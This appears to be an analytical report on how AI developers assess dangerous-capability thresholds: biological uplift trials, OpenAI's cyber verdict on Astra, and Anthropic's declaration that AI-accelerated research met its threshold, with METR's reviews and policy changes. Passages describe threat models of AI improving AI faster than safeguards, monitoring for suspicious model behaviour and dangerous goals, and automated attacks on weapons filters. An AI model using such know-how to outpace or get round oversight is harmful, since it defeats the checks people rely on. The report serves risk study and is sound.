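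These tests are hard enough that models can fail them again, but a failure is evidence only against threats that require the tested ability. Someone who wants to copy a known pathogen doesn't have to predict the results of new experiments. A low score on the prediction test is therefore some evidence that a model can't help with novel weapons, but almost none that it can't help a novice make a known one.

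### Two precautionary verdicts in 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under the third level of its safety policy, which meant stricter filters on help with weapons and better protection of the model's weights. The company said it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the threshold for that level, though it did not claim that it had. It had ruled this out for every earlier model. gentic.news, an AI news site, likewise says the company acted despite uncertainty about the threshold.

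Part of the evidence was an uplift trial in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports in its survey of earlier trials that participants with Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those without it. Anthropic had set the mark for significant extra risk at five times, so on a literal reading the model was only about halfway to it.

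The control group scored 25%, so a fivefold gain would have required a score of 125%. Unless the scale ran past 100%, no model could have reached that threshold, however dangerous it was. Any limit that a company states as a ratio has this weakness, because a higher control score leaves less room for improvement. Anthropic was right not to treat a ratio of 2.53 as a pass.

OpenAI reached a similar verdict that summer. It later recalled that in June 2025 its models were approaching the High threshold for biology, and that it set out plans for stronger safeguards and more testing. In July it released ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and carries out tasks for the user. This was the first model OpenAI treated as High in biology. It applied the same reasoning to GPT-5 in August. According to ConductAtlas's copy of the GPT-5 system card (the safety document that accompanies a release), OpenAI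 did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but chose a "precautionary approach".

So a rating of High can mean either that the company has shown that its model has the ability or that it couldn't rule this out. It is wrong to cite these two decisions as findings that AI can help amateurs build biological weapons, because the companies had only failed to rule that out. It would be equally wrong to say that they found nothing, since they found that they could no longer rely on their best argument for safety.

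The High rating has also become less informative as more models receive it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) treats all three models in that family as High in both biology and cybersecurity, including Luna, the cheapest. Readers have to look at the evidence behind the rating to tell whether Sol, the flagship, is more dangerous than Luna.

### What the uplift trials found

Uplift trials come closest to measuring what the thresholds describe, because they test what people do with a model rather than what the model can answer. The first controlled trials, by the research institute RAND and by OpenAI, used models from 2023 and gave people written planning tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on biology problems they solved on a computer. Gupta and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, tested attack planning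 again with a much larger sample. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested novices in a laboratory.

| Trial | Participants | Task | Result with AI, compared with the internet alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 15 teams | Plan a biological attack | No significant difference in how workable the plans were (p = 0.64) |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 experts, 50 students | Written tasks on creating a threat | Accuracy 0.88 points higher for experts and 0.25 for students, out of 10; not significant |
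| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | Novices | Eight sets of computer-based problems | 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) |
| Gupta and colleagues, 2026 | 139 non-experts in the biology part | Write or revise an attack plan | No "material uplift" in biology |
| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | 153 novices | Laboratory work | 0.79 times the completion rate (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |

The results look contradictory mainly because the tasks differ. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that compares the large gain on computer tasks with the null result in the laboratory, suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. Even on computer tasks, people limited the results. The novices in Zhang and colleagues' trial beat experts on most of the problem sets where a comparison was possible, but did worse than the AI models did alone.

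Gupta and colleagues' biology results show that a model's instruction can sound expert without being useful. Specialists rated the instruction as expert-level or better in 19% of cases, above the study's mark of 10%. Yet the plans people wrote with the model were not materially better than those they wrote with a search engine. On average, the specialists, who didn't know which plans had involved AI, gave an AI-assisted biology plan about a 7% chance of leading to the delivery of a weapon.

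An improvement counted as "material" only if it was statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons, spanned at least a tenth of the scale, and appeared both when people wrote a plan from scratch and when they revised one. This strict rule protects against false alarms, but "no material uplift" can include real gains that missed one condition. In chemistry, for instance, the model helped people revise the operational side of their plans, but the verdict was still negative. Only the radiological part met the rule, and the developers added protections and retested the model before wider release.

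### The laboratory trial

The trial by Hong and colleagues is the largest so far to test novices in a physical laboratory; earlier hands-on trials had ten participants or fewer. The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions. Participants had to complete five tasks that together stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff gave them goals and an equipped laboratory but no instructions. A control group of 76 could use the internet without AI, and 77 others could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous answers. The staff who assessed the results didn't know who had used AI.

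Four people with AI and five without it completed the three core tasks, which was the main measure. The interval around the ratio of these rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from AI cutting a novice's chance of success by about three quarters to AI multiplying it by about 2.6.

The interval is so wide because hardly anyone succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

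Other measures leaned towards the AI group, which was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. In the cell-growing task, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, a difference just short of statistical significance. After seeing the data, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplies success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This estimate is the most useful result for policy because it leaves open whether AI helped at all but makes a fivefold gain very unlikely for novices using the models of mid-2025. Forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues said that if a future trial showed a fivefold gain, they would double their estimate of the chance of a human-caused outbreak.

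Tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire only by doing laboratory work, may explain why models that outscore virologists on written tests helped so little. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which fits this explanation, since video shows technique better than text. If hands-on skill is the barrier, better chatbots might not change much.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) examined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks and found another cause. In one task, participants first had to choose which pieces of DNA to join and by which method, which they could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group who requested the right pieces, but many had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used both the right pieces and the right method in their final attempt,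 and 12 of those succeeded. The success rate at the hands-on stage may therefore have been as high as 41%, rather than the 21% that the original count implied.

The models had often given bad advice on that choice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. Nobody knows how the participants who chose wrongly would have done in the lab, so the 41% is an upper estimate. Still, the reanalysis weakens the case for treating the result as a lasting fact about novices, because a good part of it seems to reflect the 2025 models, which are now out of date.

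### Null results and high scores in the argument over release

The laboratory trial doesn't show that any help AI gives novices is too small to be dangerous, as some readers have concluded. Its upper limit of 2.62 is slightly above 2.53, the gain that Anthropic's planning trial found for Opus 4 before the company strengthened its safeguards. The two trials measured different things, but a null result that can't exclude a gain of this size doesn't show that the stronger safeguards were unnecessary. The abstract's conclusion that the models "did not substantially increase" completion is also slightly too strong. Active Site, the group that ran the trial, is more careful in its plain summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, which reports no statistically significant advantage on the hardest measure, along with a positive trend.

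Hong and colleagues also warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. Their participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to the models. More practised users might have got more help from the same models. But the trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so success in it wouldn't have shown that someone could complete a real project.

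Novices may also be the wrong group to focus on. AI may help people with some university training in biology sooner, because they can ask more precise questions and recognise bad answers. A null result for novices provides very little evidence about whether AI helps people with that training.

People misread high scores just as carelessly. Gupta and colleagues point out that an early classroom exercise, in which chatbots gave non-scientists information that could be misused, had no control group, so it couldn't show whether a search engine would have done as well. Experts can also overestimate how much AI helps. Specialists and superforecasters predicted that about five times as many people in the laboratory trial's AI group would complete the core tasks as actually did.

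Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier, and cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical work to build a bomb. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, warn against relying on attackers' inexperience for security, since the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. These are good reasons to doubt that the barrier will hold, but they don't show how much AI lowers it, and the Norwegian attacker worked years before chatbots existed. To support the claim in their title, Brent and McKelvey would need evidence that people with AI can do more than people without it.

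Thin evidence matters most when a company plans to publish a model's weights, because it can't take them back if the verdict is wrong. Anterola and colleagues allow for the possibility that open weights expose the public to more harm than ordinary public access, because users can copy the model, retrain it and build it into automated tools. Filters on a hosted model give some protection against a mistaken verdict.

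Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shows how a company can use a small trial to inform a release. Reflection wanted to know whether its Beam model would add risk beyond Kimi K3, a rival model. It gave novices five hours to write a laboratory plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus, with one of the two models as their only resource. Reflection acknowledges that the result was not statistically significant and that nobody checked whether the plans would work in a laboratory.

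Because the trial has no internet-only group, it can compare Beam with Kimi K3 but can't measure how much either one adds to what people could do without AI. A non-significant difference in a small sample also doesn't show that the two models are equally safe. Drug trials use a better method, in which researchers state in advance the largest difference they would accept, then check that the whole confidence interval stays within it. A very small trial would almost never pass, and it shouldn't when it has too little data to settle the question.

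### The verdicts of 2026

In cybersecurity, OpenAI has gone from being unable to rule out that a model had crossed a threshold to saying that one has. Less than a month after the company's August announcement about Astra, *Path to Astra* (2026) stated that the model met the Critical threshold.

OpenAI relied on more than a benchmark score. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. While working on these, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then had it target a well-defended browser and operating system, and it found unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks.

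This is much stronger evidence than any biological test provides, because the model did what the threshold describes. Testers can let an AI model break into real software in a sealed environment and report the flaws to its maintainers, but there is no safe equivalent for a pathogen. Deciding whether the model meets the threshold still takes some judgement, because the threshold refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems" and OpenAI's published examples cover only a few. The company chose the cautious reading. The benchmark results also came from a version with special access for defensive work, so they show what the model can do rather than what an ordinary user can get from it.

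Verdicts on biological risk still depend on indirect evidence. Anthropic now assesses known and novel weapons as separate threat models. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, it concluded that the model met its threshold for known weapons but not the one for novel weapons, and it introduced protections for both. gentic.news argues that gaps in measurement bias such verdicts towards "not crossed", and suggests intermediate warning levels. This bias exists wherever a company requires proof of an ability that nobody can safely demonstrate. Protecting against both threats reduces the harm from a wrong verdict, but only while the company chooses to do more than its verdict requires.

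Anthropic's August 2026 risk report also changed the threshold for novel weapons. It used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make them, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic says that its models may give significant uplift to the relevant people but don't meet the new threshold. Under the old wording, that statement would have been hard to reconcile with a verdict of "not crossed". The company rates the risk from both kinds of weapon as low, with substantial uncertainty about novel ones, according to the news feed Webull.

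Trials of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, show how much the verdict depends on the wording. In one trial, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 with the model and 0.37 with only the internet, a significant gain. But in a trial on catastrophic scenarios, no participant wrote a plan that graders judged both highly uplifted and credibly executable, according to *CB Threat Models*, a summary of Anthropic's methods. The summary also lists the model's weaknesses, including trouble telling workable approaches from unworkable ones. The model seems to help experts considerably but not to replace them, which arguably meets the old wording and clearly falls short of the new one.

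One argument for the change is that "significantly help" is vague, so help with minor tasks might meet that threshold without bringing anyone much closer to a weapon. The new threshold, substitution for a scarce expert, describes a specific bottleneck, and testers can compare a model with real experts. It also makes it possible again to argue that a model is below the threshold, since current models still fail at some of what such an expert can do. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August document, accepts substitution as a reasonable main scenario but objects to making it the only one. A team that already has an expert could use AI to work much faster or test many more designs without replacing anybody. The new threshold doesn't cover that team, so a verdict of "not crossed" isn't evidence that the team poses little risk.

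## One threshold from definition to declaration: AI that speeds up AI research

Anthropic has also reworded its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research several times. The threat model is that AI takes over the work of improving AI, so that new abilities arrive faster than anyone can test for them or build safeguards against them. A company could then cross its other thresholds in quick succession. Evidence should be easier to get here than in biology, because nobody can safely watch an amateur make a pathogen, but Anthropic can watch its own researchers at work. In 2026 it also let METR look at much of the same data. Even so, better data is not enough to settle whether a company has crossed the threshold.

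### From a junior researcher's job to the pace of progress

The threshold dates from October 2024, when it covered AI that could significantly advance AI development. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in its July version, has a changelog that records how the definition changed after that:

| Date | What AI would have to do | What someone would have to measure |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025, lower level | Fully automate entry-level AI research work | Whether a model can do a junior researcher's job |
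| March 2025, higher level | Dramatically speed up "effective scaling", the combined growth in training compute and in how efficiently algorithms use it | How fast models improve, and how much of that is due to AI |
| February 2026 | Fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams | The pace of progress or the productivity of researchers, depending on the reading |
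| July 2026, by replacement | Substitute for all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost | Whether a model can do all of their jobs |
| July 2026, by pace | Plausibly account for much of a doubling in the pace of progress, which Anthropic either observes or expects | The pace now, the pace without AI, the fastest earlier pace, and a forecast |

A tester can check whether a model can do a junior researcher's job by giving it the kind of work that such a person does. Checking how much AI has sped up progress means looking at a whole company and estimating how fast it would be moving without AI. Nobody can observe that speed once every researcher uses AI.

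The February wording described compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Anthropic later acknowledged that readers could take this to mean doubling either the rate at which AI improves or the productivity of researchers, and it revised the definition in April. An example in the policy helps show how large the difference is. In a normal year, training compute triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, for an overall gain of ninefold. Doubling the pace fits two such years into one, for a gain of 81-fold. If compute still only triples, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress.

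Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that this takes much more than three times the research labour, because researchers also need computers to test their ideas on. Cotra, who works at METR, uses a simple model in which labour and computing for experiments matter equally. Algorithmic progress then rises with the square root of labour. Combining that model with the policy's example gives these figures:

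| Researchers work | Algorithms improve | AI as a whole improves |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times as fast | 1.4 times as fast | 1.2 times as fast |
| 4 times as fast | 2 times as fast | 1.5 times as fast |
| 9 times as fast | 3 times as fast | 2 times as fast |

The model is crude. Cotra estimates that Anthropic would need perhaps a tenfold labour speed-up today, because each improvement is harder to find than the last. But if the model is even roughly right, a company could double its researchers' productivity and see so little change in its models' progress that it might mistake it for noise.

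On 8 July 2026 Anthropic settled another ambiguity by deciding that the threshold would not be crossed if progress were steady but would be slowing sharply without AI. Its reason was that the threshold is meant to catch the start of a process in which AI improves AI faster and faster. That is a fair reason, and Anthropic published it before its next verdict. But the change narrowed the definition a week before the date that the next risk report covered, and the company had been tracking its own pace since at least February. Anthropic concedes in the changelog that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

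### Sixteen members of staff

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) judged the risk from automated research to be very low. It argued that if Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model, couldn't do an entry-level researcher's job, it was far from automating research as a whole. By then, the automated tests no longer helped show that the model fell short of that job. Opus 4.6 had reached or nearly reached the top score on most tasks in one internal set. On another it scored 0.613, above the 0.6 cutoff past which Anthropic could no longer use the test to rule out equivalence to a junior researcher.

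Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. It asked them whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to the tools around it. Anthropic reported that none of them believed it could.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) recounts that five of the 16 people at first gave a different answer. Anthropic went back to those five and concluded that they had been thinking of another threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of them never answered the question directly, and METR objected in its original review that Anthropic had counted this missing answer as a "no". An accurate summary would have been that 15 people thought the model would probably fall short and one hadn't answered.

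Going back only to people whose answers implied danger can only make the result more reassuring, because anyone who misread the question and wrongly chose the reassuring answer wouldn't have heard from the company. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, though it saw only summaries of the conversations.

The answer options were a bigger problem. The lowest was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so fifteen people who each put the chance at 40% would have produced the same headline result as fifteen who put it at zero. A 40% chance would not justify calling a risk very low. Staff also read at the start of the survey that Anthropic would use it to rule the threshold in or out, and the key question was in a table about abilities that "we don't expect to see".

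The survey tested for the 2025 threshold, but the policy now also covered dramatic acceleration, so better questions wouldn't have fixed the argument. METR gives the example of AI that writes all the code, runs the experiments and analyses the results while people choose the direction. Such a system wouldn't have replaced the researchers, but progress could be much faster. In the same survey, staff estimated that the model raised their productivity by between 30% and 700%, with a median of 100%, which is a doubling. If Anthropic had read its February wording as referring to productivity, the median estimate would have placed the company at the threshold.

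That figure doesn't deserve much weight either. METR, which has run trials of AI's effect on software developers, doubts that people can judge how AI affects their own work. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a critique of a later staff survey, the AI safety group Redwood Research asks Anthropic to publish the survey question and how long people spent answering it, or else to say that it doesn't take the result very seriously.

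METR still agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on the lack of any credible report, after months of public use, of the model automating a dangerous field of research. With only the evidence in Anthropic's report, METR would probably have disagreed. So it would be a mistake to cite METR's agreement as support for the survey.

### "Less than a factor of 2"

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic saw signs that its models were speeding up research. In August the company still held that it had not reached the threshold, but with less confidence than before, according to the technology site SiliconANGLE.

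Anthropic's public risk report put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". METR read a private version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from the numbers in it, according to Zinner (2026), *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, a newsletter article on the case. METR thought the public version understated the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed what METR calls the early-warning threshold. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards "not crossed".

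The public statement was true, since 1.97 is less than 2. It was also close to uninformative. Suppose that the estimate has a median of 1.97 and a standard deviation of 15%, or about 0.3. The limit of 2 is then only a tenth of a standard deviation above the median, which leaves a 46% chance that the true value is higher. The 15% is an assumption, but the result hardly depends on it:

| Assumed spread around 1.97 | Chance that the true value exceeds 2 |
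|---|---|
| 5% | 38% |
| 15% | 46% |
| 30% | 48% |

With a 15% spread, the median would have to be about 1.6 or lower to support "below two" with 95% confidence. A reader who saw only the public phrase could not tell 1.97 from 1.6 or 1.2. An equally short phrase, "about two, and we can't tell which side", would have conveyed the uncertainty.

A pace above two wouldn't have been enough to meet the definition, which also requires that AI plausibly account for much of the doubling. Anthropic was fairly confident that other factors had caused the 2025 speed-up, though it believed its models had become a key reason the faster trend continued. But the July definition also covers a doubling that the company expects, so at 1.97, Anthropic needed some reason to think the pace would level off just short of two.

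### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

On 5 November METR published a second, larger piece of work, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's news summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to about 2.5 full-time posts was at the company from 12 August to 29 October. The team held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, though companies give it access and free use of their models.

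METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The public part of the evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks on one scale. The answer varies with the method:

| Estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Main analysis, Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
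| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, with 1.3 or 3 no great surprise |

The main interval is roughly as wide as the 15% spread assumed above and extends well below and well above two. Outsiders who repeat the calculation will probably get a lower figure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic's unreleased models raise the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Lorica (2026) stresses in a commentary on the assessment, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not carry over to messier work.

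The 1.4 is harder to explain, and METR offers two possible reasons for it. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. In that case, the 1.9 is partly an artefact. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

METR's comparison period also differs slightly from the policy's. The policy requires double the fastest sustained pace that Anthropic had seen over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. METR compared the past year with an average over 19 months. If Anthropic moved faster than that average at some earlier stage, twice the average falls short of what the policy requires. METR lists an unusually slow historical rate among the reasons its estimate could be too high.

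METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has gone from 1 to 2, it would be about 1.2 without AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the explanation, but thinks that factors other than AI probably mattered more in late 2025. Another condition in the policy is that the trend looks likely to lead to even greater acceleration. On this, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year.

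Readers can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that publishing it could speed up other developers. The redactions covered METR's estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks, and forecasts for future models. METR was free to disclose that the redactions mattered, and it did. Anthropic also dropped, midway through, a planned check on how it divided its computing between capabilities and safety. METR disclosed that one of its team members had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions.

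Anthropic has a serious reason for the redactions, since publishing ways to speed up progress would worsen the risk that the threshold addresses. But the redactions leave the public with only a benchmark trend that is compatible with almost no acceleration, and METR's assurance that the hidden evidence points the same way. That assurance is quite credible, because METR had criticised Anthropic's evidence in the spring and had no share in the company's profits. It is still a judgement, and people who cite "twice as fast" as a measurement overstate it. Cotra, who had no part in the assessment and had seen only the public version, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

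### A declaration in a share prospectus

Anthropic made its own declaration five days later, in the prospectus for its stock market listing. Zinner traces how the wording changed. On 26 October the company warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, in an amended filing, it added that this had happened before and warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it announced that it had determined that the threshold was met. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

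The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, seems to contradict this. In it, Anthropic does not consider the new model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". As Zinner points out, both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. Mythos 5.2 doesn't seem close to replacing Anthropic's whole research staff, but a doubling of pace isn't a property of any single model. An investor who read only the prospectus would have thought the threshold had been crossed, and a journalist who read only the system card would have reported the opposite. Both would need to know whether Anthropic was judging a model or the direction of its research before drawing a conclusion about risk.

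Using expectations is sensible in principle, because a benchmark trend shows faster progress only after the research behind it is finished, and a company that waits for the scores will strengthen its safeguards too late. Zinner's title comes from Anthropic's admission that much of its evidence "is derived from lagging indicators". But relying on expectations leaves outsiders with even less to examine. The filing doesn't identify the future models or give the size or timing of the acceleration Anthropic expects from them, and the forecasts that METR saw are redacted. Even a single published number with a date would let people check later whether the forecast was accurate.

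The declaration also appeared in an odd place. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. A company about to sell shares has strong legal reasons to disclose the risks it knows of, and Anthropic may have made the verdict public more for those reasons than because of its safety policy, though the public record doesn't settle this.

### Google DeepMind's steady trend

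A month earlier, Google DeepMind had reported no significant speed-up in its own progress. The main evidence, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), was that the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, even though AI wrote most of the production code. One model had scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

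The two companies measure related but different things. Each tracks the pace of progress with its own capability index, but nobody outside the companies can run both indexes on the same set of models. The 88% figure describes how independently AI works, which is more relevant to Anthropic's replacement test than to its pace test, since the pace of progress could double while a person still steers every change.

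AI can also contribute substantially while the trend stays steady. By the rough arithmetic above, researchers who work twice as fast produce only about a fifth more progress, which a company could easily miss in a noisy index. AI might also be making up for the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Under the July wording, Anthropic would call that "not crossed" as well. So if Anthropic's models had followed Google DeepMind's curve, the two companies might well have reached the same verdict.

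There may also be a real difference between the companies. METR's 1.4 for all developers together is consistent with Anthropic having sped up more than the rest, but also with something peculiar in how Anthropic's models score. Applying one index to both companies' released and unreleased models over the same period would help to separate these explanations. Without that comparison, Google DeepMind's result is weak evidence against METR's estimate for Anthropic, which is itself weak evidence about the industry.

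### What the crossing required

At this threshold, Anthropic's policy sets out plans to run ambitious research projects on security, log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour, check its models systematically for dangerous goals, and attack its own safeguards more effectively than outside bounty hunters do. Anthropic didn't have to stop training or hold back a model. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, describes the obligation as pursuing the relevant goals in Anthropic's safety roadmap. The policy describes these as public goals "against which we will openly grade our progress", not hard commitments.

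The policy contains a much stricter standard for this threshold. A developer should be able to make a strong argument that neither malicious insiders nor attackers backed by the most capable states could steal or misuse its models to cause a catastrophe, and that the models are unlikely to cause one on their own. But since the February 2026 rewrite, this standard has been a recommendation to the whole industry, and Anthropic doesn't promise to follow it if other developers don't.

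Anthropic promises to delay development in two situations. In the first, it has or will imminently have a model that crosses the threshold, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In the second, there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that it has contained the risk, and Anthropic has not yet matched them. Google DeepMind's steady trend falls well short of clear evidence that the company won't soon have such a model, and it provides no evidence about OpenAI. Anthropic can therefore accept that it has met the threshold and continue development, even though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for the industry to slow down.

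Anthropic has a firmer duty when a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out information that a reader would need to judge the risk. It must then give outside reviewers a version with only legally necessary redactions and let them publish their disagreements. This would address much of what was wrong with the public evidence in August and November. But the policy defines a highly capable model as one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the research threshold. The November declaration is based on the company's expected progress, and according to the system card, the newest released model has not crossed the threshold. In the prospectus, Anthropic said that it was still evaluating the implications of meeting the threshold. If it applies the definition literally, it has met the threshold but does not yet have a model for which outside review is compulsory.

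## What companies do when a threshold is near

Anthropic's framework allowed it to continue development after declaring a threshold met. How tightly a framework binds a company depends on who makes the decisions, which safeguards the company has promised, what it has to publish, and how easily it can change the framework. Anthropic rewrote many of these terms in February 2026, and people still disagree about whether the new policy is more honest or just weaker.

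### Who decides

At Anthropic, staff experts draft each risk report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether to go ahead with development and release. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board, usually learn of the decision afterwards. Both must approve the report only if marginal risk is a major part of the case for going ahead.

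Anthropic also makes the officer responsible for interpreting the policy and, with the chief executive, for proposing changes to it. The same two people can therefore judge the evidence, decide what a threshold means and propose a new one. The board has to approve any change after consulting the trust, but the company may publish the new version on the day it takes effect, so outsiders may have no chance to object beforehand. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not whether its decisions were good.

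Anthropic's employees are a further check, since at least 200 of them receive the full risk report and staff can report suspected breaches anonymously. Until July 2026, everyone with regular clearance was supposed to see the full version, but Anthropic decided some of the contents had become too sensitive to share that widely in a company of its size.

OpenAI's 2025 framework has a similar structure: an internal advisory group makes recommendations, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them. This structure only works if there are people to do the testing. In August 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covered a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Although the framework is public, outsiders can't easily find out who is left to carry it out.

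### What version 3 changed

In version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, Anthropic publicly committed itself not to train or release any model that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Most readers took this as a promise to pause if the safeguards weren't ready. Version 3.0 dropped it. The other main changes, drawn largely from GovAI's comparison of the two versions, are these:

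| Subject | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready in time | Implied pause in training and release | Delay promised only in certain situations that depend on competitors |
| Security strong enough to stop state-backed thieves | A company commitment for more capable models | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| AI that can do an entry-level researcher's job | Anthropic must argue that it has reduced the risks to an acceptable level | Threshold removed |
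| Cyber operations | Under "active assessment", without a defined threshold | Not mentioned |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Covered, along with chemical and biological ones | Removed |
| Overall risk from the company's models | No regular report | A risk report every three to six months |
| Future safeguards | Higher safety levels, mostly undefined | A public roadmap of dated goals, which are not binding |

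Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and still promises, whatever its competitors do, to maintain the protections against chemical and biological misuse that it introduced with Claude Opus 4. The rewrite reduced its commitments to the public for when future models become more dangerous.

Anthropic gave no reason for removing the cyber category. GovAI suggests that the company may have come to think cyber risks unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's policy reserves that word for harms such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. A wave of fraud that cost billions of dollars would probably not qualify, although a single billion-dollar incident can count as catastrophic under California's law.

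The risk reports are the main thing the public got in return. In them, Anthropic has to estimate the risk that remains after its safeguards and explain why it thinks the benefits justify that risk. It has promised to say when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from rivals' models. The reports must also cover some models that the company uses only internally. The August 2026 report, for example, covered "Model 2", which Anthropic had no plan to release and which the public might otherwise never have heard of.

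The roadmap is harder to judge. One of its goals was to build, by 1 January 2027, an internal system that could find ways around the filters on biological and chemical weapons at least as well as all the participants in Anthropic's bug bounty programme combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company reached the goal on 6 October 2026, after comparing an automated system with several months of bounty results. The goal is a good one because it has a date and a test that Anthropic could have failed, but Anthropic also designed the comparison and graded the result.

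Four smaller revisions followed. In April, Anthropic clarified that it could pause even when the policy didn't require it, and later that month it let the trust request an outside review of a risk report. The May revision reworded the threshold for novel weapons. The July revision reworded the research threshold again and required the company to disclose every redaction. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic's policy page still listed the July version, 3.4, as current.

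### Why Anthropic gave up the promise

In its announcement of version 3, Anthropic credited the old policy with pushing it to build better filters against weapons misuse and with leading other developers to adopt similar frameworks within months. Anthropic had also hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but that hadn't happened.

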